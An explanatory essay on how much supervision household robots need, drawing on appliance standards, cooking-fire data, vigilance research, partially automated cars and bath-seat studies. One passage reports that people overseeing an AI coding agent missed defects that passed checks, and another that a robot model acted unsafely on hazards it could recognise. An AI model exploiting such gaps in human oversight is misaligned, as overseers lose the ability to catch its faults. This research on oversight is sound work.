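# How much supervision household robots should need: lessons from appliance safety

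## What does it mean to leave an appliance or a robot unattended?

A household robot is a machine that moves around a home and does chores. Newer ones run on artificial intelligence (AI) and take instructions in ordinary language. How closely a person needs to watch one is a question of product safety, and engineers, regulators and courts have spent decades working out which household appliances may run with nobody watching.

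Suppose an owner at work messages the robot at home to fry chicken for dinner. The robot pours oil into a pan, lights the burner and adds the chicken. Nobody is home. Of the two machines running, the cooker has the accident record. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Cooking Fire Safety* lists unattended equipment as the leading factor in home cooking fires that spread beyond the pot. If the oil starts to smoke, the burner has to be turned down, and on a plain cooker a person has always had to do it.

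### Near enough to notice and act

Attended operation means using an appliance while a person is near enough to notice trouble and act. Unattended operation means using it while nobody is, whether or not anyone is at home. Someone asleep upstairs while a pan heats in the kitchen has left it unattended. Someone wearing headphones in the next room has, in effect, also left it unattended, because they would have no way of knowing that something was wrong, even though they could reach the knob in seconds.

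Remote operation is separate from being unattended because it depends on where the command comes from. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main international safety standard for household appliances, defined it in an amendment, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), as control by a command that can be given out of sight of the appliance, for instance by telephone, by sound or over a home network. An infrared handset on its own does not count. A washing machine that its owner starts by phone from the office is in remote operation, but it is also attended if someone else is in the laundry room. The forgotten frying pan was started by hand and then left, so it is unattended but not in remote operation.

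The same amendment attached conditions to remote operation. The appliance needed a visible, easily reached switch to stop it. The user had to set the running time before it could start, unless it ended its own cycle, as a dishwasher does. Controls on the appliance overrode remote commands, and an indicator had to show when it was in remote mode. A person had to turn that mode on by hand, so someone had to be at an oven before it could be started from the office. The IEC waived most of these conditions for appliances that can run continuously without hazard, such as fans, refrigerators and storage water heaters.

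The frying robot fits this scheme badly. The owner's message is clearly a remote command to the robot, but the robot turns the cooker's knob as a person would, so it triggers none of the safeguards against remote starting. The cooker has no remote mode to set and no running time to enter. One could argue that the owner's message also controls the cooker, and that the conditions ought to apply. The IEC was thinking of telephones and home networks, and either reading is possible.

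### Four degrees of supervision

Between standing over a pan and leaving the country there is a range. Four degrees cover most of what happens in homes:

- Constant presence: a person stays in the room and keeps an eye on the machine.
- Periodic checks: a person is elsewhere in the home and comes back at intervals.
- A person on call: someone will come, or take over, when an alarm or the machine itself summons them.
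- None: nobody learns of trouble until they next walk in.

These differ mainly in how long a problem can last before a person deals with it. If someone looks in every ten minutes, a fault that begins at a random moment goes unseen for five minutes on average and ten at worst. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the hazard grows, and official cooking advice follows this logic. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Cooking Safety* tells people to stay in the kitchen while they fry, boil, grill or broil. For simmering, baking and roasting, it recommends only regular checks, a timer and someone at home. An older U.S. Fire Administration page, *Cooking Fire Safety*, has nearly the same list but puts boiling with simmering, baking and roasting. Both pages advise having someone at home for every kind of cooking they list.

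Being on call is the hardest of the four to define. It counts as unattended operation because the person is not near enough to notice a problem, and it works only if something else detects the problem and raises the alarm. An owner asleep with a working smoke alarm is on call. So is a worker at a robot company who stands ready for teleoperation, which is control of a robot by a person elsewhere who sees through its cameras. A teleoperator who watches the video without a break comes close to constant presence, but sees only what the cameras point at and can act only through the robot's arms. If the connection drops or the robot itself is on fire, the teleoperator can no longer see or act.

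### What a supervisor does

Keeping an eye on an appliance or a robot involves four jobs: noticing a problem, deciding what to do, intervening, and warning or rescuing other people. A pan of oil shows how much these jobs differ.

Noticing means seeing smoke or grease starting to boil, which the U.S. Fire Administration gives as the signs to turn the burner off. Deciding means recognizing the danger and choosing the right response, and acting on instinct can be dangerous. The American Burn Association's *Cooking Safety for All* (2025) warns against throwing water on a kitchen fire, which can spread the flames, and against moving the pot, which can spill its burning contents. A supervisor who notices the fire at once but runs to the sink with the pan therefore makes things worse. Intervening in a pan fire on the stove means covering the pan with a lid or baking sheet, turning off the heat and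 leaving it alone until it cools. For a fire inside an oven, it means keeping the door shut. If the fire gets out of control, it means getting everybody out and calling the fire service.

People seem to put out many home fires without anyone recording it. *Comparison of the characteristics of fire and non-fire households* estimates, from a telephone survey that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ran in 2004–2005, that there were 7.4 million home fires and that 96.6% of them were never reported to a fire department. Some of those fires must have gone out by themselves, but a great many presumably ended because someone was there to put them out, for example by covering a pan with a lid. A machine that takes over from that person has to be able to put out a fire as well as notice it.

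Safety devices usually replace some of the jobs and leave the rest. A smoke alarm notices and warns, and does nothing to the pan.

### An iron that switches itself off

An automatic shutoff cuts an appliance's heat or power when the appliance passes a set limit on time, temperature or position. Hamilton Beach's *Professional Iron with Auto Shutoff 14980* describes a common example, an iron that switches off within 30 seconds if it falls on its face or side and after 15 minutes if someone leaves it standing on its heel. Such irons have a sensor for position and movement, a timer that runs while the iron is still, and a switch in the heating circuit.

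An iron's automatic shutoff does only some of the supervisor's four jobs. The sensor detects whether the iron is moving, an engineer decided years earlier how long it may sit still, and the switch cuts the current. The shutoff has no means of warning or rescue, and cutting the current does not put out a shirt that is already alight. The arrangement works because an iron can go wrong in so few ways that checking for movement and turning the iron off deal with most of them.

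The shutoff compensates for a person's absence, whereas a protective control is there only to prevent harm if the normal control fails. Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005), which reproduces the international standard of the time, defines thermostats and thermal cut-outs separately. A thermostat opens and closes the circuit during normal operation to keep the temperature between limits. A thermal cut-out acts during abnormal operation, when the temperature leaves its intended range, and the user cannot change its setting. Some cut-outs restore the current once the part has cooled, others stay off until a person resets them, and a thermal link works once and then needs replacing. The choice matters for an appliance that runs alone, because a cut-out that resets itself can let a faulty heater start again with nobody there, while a manual reset requires someone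 to return to the appliance.

Testers check that protection does not depend on the part that has failed. Under IEC's 2006 amendment, they short-circuit any relay contact that operates in the normal heating test, to simulate a contact that has welded shut, and then run the appliance. Cookers can also have a temperature-limiting control, which, unlike a shutoff, lets cooking continue while automatically keeping the pan or burner below the temperature at which cooking oil ignites.

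All of these devices are designed to bring about a safe state, the condition a machine goes to when something is wrong. For an iron and most other appliances, that state is "off". A robot may not have such a simple safe state. If it loses power while holding a pan of hot oil, it may also lose its grip or balance, and if something goes wrong when it is halfway between stove and table, there may be no single response that is always right.

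Designers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as leaving an iron face down to answer the door. The IEC's examples of careless use include storing small appliances while still plugged in and putting flammable material on top of heating appliances.

### Who makes the rules

Legislators pass the statutes, and regulators such as the federal agency CPSC enforce product-safety law and can issue binding rules and seek recalls. Standards bodies write most of the technical detail. IEC, which brings together national committees from around the world, describes its publications as "recommendations for international use" in the current edition of its appliance standard, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020). UL, an American standards and testing organisation, originally Underwriters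 Laboratories, publishes the US version, UL 60335-1.

Documents of this kind are voluntary standards, which are technical safety specifications that are not themselves law but that sellers, insurers or regulators may require in practice. Standards Malaysia notes in its foreword that compliance does not by itself give immunity from legal obligations. A court can still find that a compliant product has a design defect, meaning a fault in its design, rather than in its manufacture or warnings, that makes the maker liable.

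### Why a robot is harder to write rules for

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot. In the version that now dominates research, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fry the chicken", outputs movements for the arms and hands, then repeats the process with new images. Developers train the model on many examples rather than writing out the movements, and it responds to whatever the cameras show, including scenes nobody anticipated. An engineer can list every stage of a washing machine's cycle and ask what happens if the valve sticks at each one, but there is no such list for the robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the difficulty less to the chores than to the homes, which are unstructured and full of people, with ambiguous instructions and users who are not experts.

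IEC's method starts with a description of ordinary use. For appliances designed on new principles, IEC suggests that countries consider defining normal operation and specifying whether the appliance runs attended or unattended. Normal operation can be defined in a few lines for an iron, but it is much less clear what it would be for a robot that will attempt any task its owner can describe.

Good average performance does not answer the worry either. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a year at that pace, it would have to act as intended about 99.99997% of the time. Most mistakes would be trivial, such as dropping a sock. But the same kind of slip, such as a grip that closes a centimetre too far to the left, is harmless over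 a laundry basket and serious over a pan of oil. A single reliability figure is therefore of little use in deciding which chores are safe to leave unattended.

A robot that supervises itself may do some of the four jobs well and others badly. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested robot-control models on 91 hazardous household scenes, drawn from safety standards and home-insurance surveys, and 12 harmless ones for comparison. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the model's own actions changed what it saw next. One example, involving OpenAI's recent model GPT-6 Astra, showed that a model that handles a risk safely when asked to recognise it may not behave safely when controlling the robot. The scenes were tabletop tasks, much simpler than a kitchen in use, but a robot watching a stove would also need to act on the hazards it notices. It would need to do so quickly, because a correct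 warning is not much use after the oil has caught fire. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) singles out slow perception and missing common sense as sources of dangerous errors.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot finish the job. This is a research agenda rather than a description of any existing robot. People expect roughly the same of anyone minding a stove, who may ruin the dinner but should not let the house burn down.

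Accidents of this kind are rare in any one home, so personal experience is a poor guide to the risk. Fire rates are therefore given per household-year, meaning one household observed for one year. A machine that started one fire per thousand household-years would seem safe to nearly everyone who owned one, but if a hundred million homes had one, there would be 100,000 fires a year. For each chore, the evidence has to establish how long a fault can run before it hurts someone or starts a fire, and whether anything other than a person can notice the fault, choose the right response and carry it out in that time.

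## Why does unattended cooking start so many fires?

A frying pan of oil on an electric burner turned to high catches fire in about ten minutes. *Study of Technology for Detecting Pre-Ignition Conditions of Cooking-Related Fires* (Johnsson, 1998) describes tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, in which half a litre of cold soybean oil was heated in a 26 cm pan with the burner on high. In four tests the oil ignited after 594 to 637 seconds. Two pans of bacon ignited after 561 and 605 seconds.

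The cooker was working properly. A pan of water on the same burner would have stayed at about 100°C until it boiled dry, because steam carries the heat away. Oil doesn't boil at cooking temperatures, so it keeps getting hotter for as long as the burner stays on high.

### From hot oil to a burning kitchen

Cooking oil starts to smoke above 200°C, depending on the kind. As it gets hotter, it breaks down and gives off flammable vapour, which eventually autoignites, meaning it catches fire without a spark or flame. CPSC's *Study of Technology for Detecting Pre-Ignition Conditions of Cooking Related Fires* (1998), which followed up the NIST work with 94 more tests, reports oil temperatures of 346 to 410°C at ignition. The underside of the pan was hotter, at 386 to 494°C. Sugar ignited at only about 300°C.

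There is some warning before oil catches fire. In one of Johnsson's french-fry tests, carbon monoxide above the pan began to rise about five minutes before the oil ignited. If the visible signs last about as long, someone who looks in every ten minutes has only an even chance of seeing them. Turning the burner off in the last few seconds may not prevent a fire, because an electric coil is much hotter than the pan and keeps heating it after the current stops. When CPSC staff switched burners off at set oil temperatures, the oil heated up by another 16 to 50°C, and in some tests it caught fire with the burner already off.

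A pan's contents matter more than its metal. Oil in stainless steel and aluminium pans ignited within a minute of each other. Ceramic pans heated unevenly, with hotter spots near the coil. A thin film of 30 ml of oil pooled and did not always ignite. The heat setting made the biggest difference. When CPSC staff heated half a litre of oil at medium-high in steel, aluminium and ceramic pans, the temperature levelled off and nothing caught fire. A more powerful burner might ignite the oil at the same setting.

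Food in the pan delays ignition. In Johnsson's tests, oil with three chicken legs in it took about 31 minutes to catch fire with the burner on high throughout, presumably because the water in the meat absorbed heat. Oil already warm from a spell on medium-low caught fire six to seven minutes after the burner was turned up to high. So the most dangerous times for the robot frying chicken in an empty house are while the oil heats up and after the chicken comes out. Real kitchens seem to follow the same pattern. In a 1999 CPSC study of range fires, 83% of frying fires began in the first 15 minutes of cooking.

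Staff at both laboratories capped the burning pans and cooled them with carbon dioxide, and at NIST they sometimes had to put out oil that had reignited. Because neither laboratory let the flames climb, the tests did not measure how long flames take to reach the cabinets. *Home Cooking Fires* (Hall and McGree, 2023) describes a fire in a Pennsylvania apartment that killed a man who had fallen asleep in the next room while oil heated on the stove. The fire spread to the cabinets and through the whole kitchen, and it was already dying down when the fire department arrived.

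### Counting the fires

US fire departments attended an estimated 158,400 home cooking fires a year in 2017–2021, 44% of all reported home fires, according to Hall and McGree of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit that writes fire codes and compiles US fire statistics. Each year these fires killed 470 people, injured 4,150 and destroyed $1.15 billion of property. Unattended equipment was a factor in 28% of the fires and 48% of the deaths. That is about five deaths per 1,000 fires involving unattended equipment, compared with about two per 1,000 other cooking fires.

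The range tests and the death rate are better evidence than the 28% figure that walking away is dangerous. In the tests, a pan went from safe to burning within minutes, and the death rate is more than twice as high when nobody is watching. The 28% does not prove the danger because, if cooks spent 28% of their cooking time out of the room, unattended cooking would account for 28% of fires even if leaving made no difference.

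The 28% figure is also imprecise. Firefighters file reports with the National Fire Incident Reporting System (NFIRS), which the U.S. Fire Administration runs, and NFPA combines those reports with its own annual survey of fire departments to get national estimates. The form does not require a cause for fires that stayed inside the pot or oven, as most cooking fires do. Firefighters probably also record some fires from unattended pans under other codes, such as "abandoned or discarded materials", which accounts for another 10% of fires. Hall and McGree think firefighters may often use "unattended or unsupervised person" for unattended cooking, although that code is meant for people who lacked care, such as children home alone. This suggests that 28% is more likely too low than too high.

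Firefighters have to give more detail about fires that spread beyond the pot. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Cooking Fires in Residential Buildings (2017-2019)* (2021) lists unattended equipment as a factor in 37% of the larger fires whose reports named a contributing factor. It estimates 187,500 cooking fires and 165 deaths a year. Its death estimate is about a third of NFPA's, though their injury estimates are much closer, at 3,325 and 4,150. Both organisations start from NFIRS, so the gap in deaths probably comes from how each one classifies fires and scales up the counts. The human death rate from cooking fires is uncertain by a factor of about three, which matters if robots are to be held to it.

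According to the association's newer averages, reported in Campus Safety's news item *NFPA* (2025), unattended equipment was a factor in 25% of cooking fires and 43% of deaths in 2020–2024. These figures don't show that cooks have become more careful, because the two periods share two years and changes in the reporting forms have affected these statistics before. A new version of NFIRS in 1999 made small fires easier to record, and the number of reported cooking fires went up. From 2012, firefighters had to name the equipment involved whenever the heat source indicated that there was some, a rule that lapsed with the 2015 data. Reported cooking fires reached a new high every year from 2012 to 2015 and then fell.

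*Home Fires Involving Cooking Equipment* (Ahrens, 2010) estimated an average of 154,700 fires and 460 deaths a year for 2004–2008. *Home Cooking Fires* (Ahrens, 2020) estimated 172,900 fires and 550 deaths a year for 2014–2018. The averages later fell to 158,400 fires and 470 deaths.

Between 1980–1984 and 2017–2021, deaths from all American home fires fell from 4,830 to 2,610 a year, while deaths from cooking fires fell only from 500 to 470. Hall and McGree ranked cooking second among causes of home fire deaths, and NFPA's *Cooking Fire Facts and Figures* (2025) now ranks it first.

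These figures all leave out unreported fires. In the CPSC's telephone survey, about 97% of fires went unreported. If that share holds for cooking fires today, 158,400 reported fires would mean roughly 4.7 million in all. This estimate is crude because it applies an old rate for all fires to recent cooking fires. But it suggests that a robot maker who counted every brief flare-up would be using a much stricter measure than the official record.

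### Burners, ovens and electric coils

Ranges and cooktops were involved in 53% of reported cooking fires and 88% of the deaths. Hall and McGree report 4.9 deaths per 1,000 range and cooktop fires, against 0.4 for ovens. A fire that starts in an oven is less likely to spread because the oven is a closed metal box. The death rate was slightly higher for deep fryers than for ranges, at 6.0. It was much higher for hot plates and food warmers, at 29.5, although these appliances caused relatively few fires.

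The type of burner matters as well. The rates below cover reported range and cooktop fires only, for 2017–2021.

| Per million household-years | Electric | Gas | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 815 | 345 | 650 |
| Deaths | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Injuries | 31.6 | 8.8 | 23.5 |

Overall, there was one reported fire in about 1,500 household-years and one death in about 320,000. Electric cookers had 2.4 times the fire rate of gas cookers. The death rates in the table give the same ratio, although Hall and McGree put it at 1.9 in their text.

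They offer two reasons why electric stoves are worse than gas. People can see a gas flame, but they may not notice that an electric burner is on or still hot. An electric burner also takes time to cool, so oil can ignite after someone has switched the burner off.

A third reason is that electric coils heated the pan faster in laboratory tests. When Johnsson fried chicken normally and then turned the burner to high, the oil caught fire after 19 to 20 minutes on the electric coil and 43 to 47 minutes on gas. Two pans of oil without food never ignited on the gas burner, even though it had the higher power rating. More of a gas flame's heat probably escapes around the sides of the pan. Johnsson ran only four tests on one model of gas range, though, and CPSC staff did get oil to ignite on gas.

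Some of the difference may come from the homes rather than the cookers, because the rates do not adjust for who lives in each home. Apartments account for 31% of reported home fires but 47% of reported cooking fires, partly because many have monitored alarms that bring the fire department out for a smoking pan. If electric cookers are more common in apartments, that would raise their count of reported fires, but it would not explain much of their higher death count.

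### Who dies

Nearly all cooking fires stay in the room where they began. The 3% that spread further caused 72% of the deaths.

Two-thirds of the people who died were away from where the fire started. Some of them were probably the cook, since 28% of all victims had been involved in starting the fire but were elsewhere when it began. Another 38% were elsewhere and had no part in starting it. About a quarter of the victims were asleep, and 15% were unable to act, possibly because of disability or impairment. More than half were 55 or older, and people aged 85 and over had 5.5 times the average risk of dying in a cooking fire.

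Most of the people who died were at home but away from the stove, so leaving a pan on while the household sleeps is a different risk from leaving it on in an empty home. A fire in an empty home can still destroy it and, in an apartment building, endanger the neighbours.

An owner who relies on a smoke alarm to alert them when they leave the kitchen may get repeated false alarms, or no warning until the pan is already burning. Smoke alarms were present in the fires that caused 76% of the deaths, though they were not necessarily working or close enough to wake anyone. In 10 of 14 CPSC tests with a range hood, ceiling fan or downdraft vent running, photoelectric detectors away from the hood didn't sound until after ignition. Without that airflow, they tended to go off during ordinary cooking.

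Being at the stove has its own dangers. More than half of the people who survived with injuries got hurt while trying to control the fire, and people aged 25 to 34 had the highest risk of injury. Clothing was the first thing to catch fire in fewer than 1% of cooking fires, but those fires caused 7% of the deaths. A robot cook could spare people that risk, since nobody would need to lean over the burner.

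### Which cooking needs someone in the room

Much like the Idaho insurance department, NFPA advises people to watch food continuously when frying, boiling or broiling (cooking under a hot element), and to stay home and check it regularly when simmering, baking or roasting. CPSC's *Put Safety on the Menu* tells people never to leave cooking food unattended, without distinguishing between cooking methods.

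The evidence supports NFPA's grading for frying and the oven. Oil heated on high can ignite in six minutes, while ovens cause less than a tenth as many deaths per fire as ranges. Boiling is harder to grade. Turning a litre of boiling water into steam takes about 2.3 megajoules, so a 2.35-kilowatt burner like the one in the NIST tests needs at least 16 minutes to boil it dry, and the food must then heat up before it can burn. When Johnsson left a pan of macaroni and cheese on high, it took more than 37 minutes to catch fire, and staff stopped a second test before anything ignited.

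Boiling looks closer to simmering if fire is the only risk considered, and the older U.S. Fire Administration page groups the two together. NFPA's stricter rule is still reasonable for a person, because a pot on high can boil over and scald someone long before it boils dry. NFPA doesn't specify how often "regularly" is, but a cook who knows a litre of water is left in the pot can wait about 15 minutes before checking it again.

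## Can people be relied on to watch?

A warning never to leave an appliance unattended works only if people obey it and notice trouble in time. American cooks have had plenty of such warnings, yet cooking fires killed only 6% fewer people a year in 2017–2021 than in 1980–1984, while deaths from all other home fires halved.

That comparison is a little unfair to the campaigns. The US population grew by about 40% over the period, so the death rate per person fell by roughly a third for cooking fires and two-thirds for other home fires. Better recording of small fires explains little of the gap, because Hall and McGree attribute only 4% of cooking deaths to fires that stayed in the pan or oven. The choice of years matters more. McKelvey (2023), in *Stats tell the story*, compared 1980–1984 with 2014–2018, and between those periods cooking was the only major cause of fire with a rising death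 toll.

Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the campaigns. Other fire deaths fell partly because fewer Americans smoke, and cooking has seen no similar change. NFPA has also changed its message over time. According to McKelvey, it focused on smoke alarms and escape plans in the few years before 2023, then made cooking the theme of its annual Fire Prevention Week. So the advice may well have saved lives, but it has not solved the problem. A robot maker who relies on the same advice should expect many owners to ignore it.

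### Why people walk away

Fire reports rarely record why a cook left the room, but some of their figures suggest reasons. US fire departments attend about 1,470 home cooking fires on Thanksgiving, compared with 430 on an average day. More people cook that day, and Hall and McGree point out that guests and television also draw them out of the kitchen. In 7% of cooking fires and 11% of cooking fire deaths, someone had turned the equipment on by accident or failed to turn it off. Many of these people presumably thought the stove was off, so a label telling them to stay with it would have made no difference.

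Investigators know more about why carers leave babies in the bath. Researchers at CPSC studied 32 infants who drowned between 1983 and 1995 while using bath seats, which are plastic seats that hold a baby upright in the tub. Of the carers who had left, 24% went to use the phone, 24% to attend to other children, 17% to fetch a towel or clothes, and 17% to do a chore. The babies were alone for six minutes on average. People who are frying food also get interrupted in all of these ways.

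Such lapses extend beyond a few reckless parents. In a Dutch survey of 1,410 parents, 6.2% said they had left their infant unsupervised in the bath, and others may have done so without admitting it (van Beelen, van Beeck and colleagues, 2013, *Correlates of Unsupervised Bathing of Infants*). *Pediatric hospital visits for unintentional drowning in bathtubs in Central Texas, USA* also reports carers leaving to get towels and clothes, and recommends collecting everything before running the water. This advice is probably more useful than another warning never to leave, because it removes a reason for leaving.

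People who know a warning can still find reasons to ignore it. CPSC's *Bath Seats; Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2003) describes carers who felt they were attending to a child if they could hear it or were in the next room. Each uneventful bath made them trust the seat more. The Commission's staff had found no practical way to stop a wet baby from climbing out of a seat, so it proposed a blunter label saying that children had drowned. It argued only that stronger wording might change what carers did.

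There is a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in how parents store medicines. Healthcare Packaging's *60,000 Kids Poisoned By Medicine Each Year* reports that the charity Safe Kids Worldwide found nine in ten parents know to keep medicines out of children's reach and sight, but only three in ten do. A warning label would tell most of these parents about a danger they already knew about.

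Even an agency that blames users for most accidents may not want to rely on them to be careful. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), which investigates product accidents, attributed at least 70% of 1,489 accidents with gas stoves and their fittings entirely to improper or careless use. NITE's *Prevention of accidents involving gas stoves etc* (2012) advised people to use stoves properly and also to choose ones with safety devices.

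### Watching something that rarely goes wrong

A person supervising a robot has to pay attention as well as stay in the room. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

The longer people watch for rare but relevant events, the less likely they are to spot them (*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, 2026). Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The usual explanation, according to *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026), is that unbroken attention is hard work even when the task itself is simple. The decrement will probably be worse for an owner who has to watch a robot do chores all afternoon than for a cook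 who fries for 15 minutes, because the cook watches for less time and has the cooking to keep them busy.

Automation makes watching harder. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, monitoring for the unexpected, while their skill at the work declines. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people pay less attention to whatever a machine handles for them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on both to argue that a human overseer may be poorly placed to catch what a machine misses.

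It is reasonable to pay less attention to a reliable machine. If a robot mishandled a pan once in 1,000 dinners, an owner who had it cook every night would see a failure about once every three years. Nearly all the time spent watching would be wasted, and most people would do something else. But failures that are rare in each home still add up across many homes, so a robot can work well enough that its owner stops watching, but not well enough to be safely left unwatched.

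### Lessons from partly automated cars

Many drivers are already expected to supervise a machine. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies that the institute, which American insurers fund, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers gave 29 volunteers a Volvo with partial automation, in three groups that used different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time.

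In the other study, 14 people drove a Tesla that monitored their attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road more around the alerts, so fewer escalations did not mean better supervision.

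Railways had the same problem with dead-man pedals, which drivers press to confirm that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* reports that drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they keep doing it when their vigilance has dropped. If an app asked a robot's owner to tap "still watching" every few minutes, the owner would probably learn to tap without watching.

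Tracking drivers' eyes is stricter, but it didn't prevent crashes in a simulator. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which 22 people each completed five 25-minute city drives. The car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. It drove faultlessly until late in the fifth drive, when it failed to respond to a low speed limit and a construction barrier and gave no warning. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier. Nineteen of the 22 either intervened too late to obey the sign or didn't intervene at all, and two hit the barrier. The drivers had looked away from the road for about a fifth of the time in every drive, but single glances away seemed to get longer with experience.

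A separate group of 23 drove the same route in a car that handed back control five times per drive, with a four-second warning. They trusted the car less, and Nkusi and colleagues concluded that the handovers kept drivers monitoring the car and improved how they intervened. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) similarly reports that drivers used to systems that let them share the steering were more ready to put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems switched off when they tried to steer. A robot that regularly gave its owner part of the job might keep the owner alert, but the owner would then be doing some of the work they bought the robot to avoid.

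Some of the driving evidence is more positive. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found higher mental workload with partial automation on, and suggested that drivers in its experiment may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. People probably try harder in a test session than on an ordinary commute. Still, AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) fairly criticizes much of the older research for testing early systems on drivers who were new to them. The Volvos in the IIHS study were 2017 models. Nkusi and colleagues tested a modern form of monitoring, but in a simulator and mostly on young men.

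Faults in finished work can be harder to see than a failing car heading towards something. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people overseeing an AI agent as it wrote computer code. Participants readily identified faulty work when it caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects that passed the available checks, while remaining confident in their judgement. The household equivalent might be a spotless kitchen with one burner still on under an empty pan. An owner who glanced in would see that the robot had finished and walk away.

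### Do safety devices make people careless?

If people watch reliable machines less, a safety device might lead them to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Bath seats are a good test of this because a baby sitting upright in one looks secure.

CPSC's reports covered 106 deaths associated with bath seats between January 1983 and October 2003, and in 103 of them no carer was present. That doesn't show that the seats made carers leave, because babies rarely drown in front of an attentive adult, whatever they are sitting in. CPSC later counted 31 infant deaths associated with infant bath tubs, a different product, between 2004 and 2015, and 30 were drownings with no carer present.

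Consumer Federation of America (2000), which was petitioning CPSC to ban the seats, cited more direct evidence. Research by Clay Mann had found that carers with bath seats ran deeper water and were more likely to leave the baby deliberately, for instance to do housework. But Mann's research centre was one of the petitioners, and parents who are willing to leave a baby alone may also be more likely to buy a seat. CPSC's own 1997 study had suggested that the seats made leaving more likely, but by 2003 the Commission was more cautious. It said that settling the question would require knowing how often carers left babies with and without seats, and that "these data do not exist."

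Thompson (2003) looked at deaths instead of behaviour. Between 1994 and 1998, 40 American babies aged 6 to 10 months drowned in the bath with a bath seat and 78 drowned without one. Sales and surveys suggested that about 45% of babies that age used seats, so the risk with a seat was about 0.6 times the risk without one (40/45 divided by 78/55). Thompson's 95% confidence interval was 0.4 to 0.9. On these figures, the seats did no harm and may have helped slightly.

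The result depends on the 45% figure, however. If only a third of babies used seats, the two risks would be about equal, and a survey that CPSC cited found that roughly 33% of new mothers owned one. Babies aged 6 to 10 months are the most likely to use one, so Thompson's figure may still be right. Consumers Union's *Comments to the Consumer Product Safety Commission* rejected the conclusions as resting on "many unproven assumptions". CPSC's staff, who also had to estimate use, found that risk was higher with a seat at 5 to 7 months and lower with a seat at 8 to 10 months.

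Later research has not resolved this. A 2008 world report on child injuries classified bath seats as harmful when people use them to prevent drowning, citing counts of deaths in Australia and the United States. Those counts alone can't show whether babies would have been safer without the seats. *Effectiveness of interventions to prevent drowning among children under age 20 years* found no new evidence. CPSC never banned the seats outright, and in 2009 it dropped its 2003 proposal in favour of a mandatory standard that Congress had ordered.

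Child-resistant medicine caps set off a similar argument. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi found that the 1972 cap requirement had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and that the trend for children swallowing painkillers generally had shifted upward. His explanation was that parents had become less careful. They might leave a stiff cap off, or leave a "childproof" bottle within reach and then become careless with unprotected products too.

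CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* reached a much more positive conclusion. CPSC staff estimated that the packaging had saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicines since the early 1970s, after accounting for the general decline in accidental child deaths and changes in how much medicine people used. Trauma Survivors Network's *Child Resistant Packaging* says the packaging contributed to a 45% reduction in child poisoning deaths between 1974 and 1992.

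The two sides may disagree partly because Viscusi counted poisonings and CPSC counted deaths. A cap that slows a child down could make poisonings less severe without much changing their number. CPSC was also defending a rule it enforces. But its estimate of lives saved is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents' carelessness cancelled the whole benefit. A device can make people less careful and still save lives if it still works when they are careless. An automatic shutoff on a stove meets that condition better than an alarm that needs someone to respond.

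### A product meant to replace the carer

Unlike bath seats, which are meant for use with a carer present, self-feeding pillows hold a bottle in a baby's mouth so that the carer can do something else. In November 2022, Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) issued a *Product Safety Alert* that describes the pillows as designed to let babies feed "without the assistance or supervision of a caregiver". OPSS told consumers to stop using them and businesses to remove them from the market immediately.

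The alert explains that babies can't take over the carer's job because they can't control the flow of milk, deal with choking or raise an alarm. Choking is silent because it blocks the airway, so a carer listening from the next room would hear nothing. OPSS concluded that the risks came entirely from the design and intended use, and "cannot be mitigated by instructions". In December 2022 OPSS's *Urgent Safety Alert issued for baby self-feeding products* (2022) extended the action to all such products and stated that they could never be made safe.

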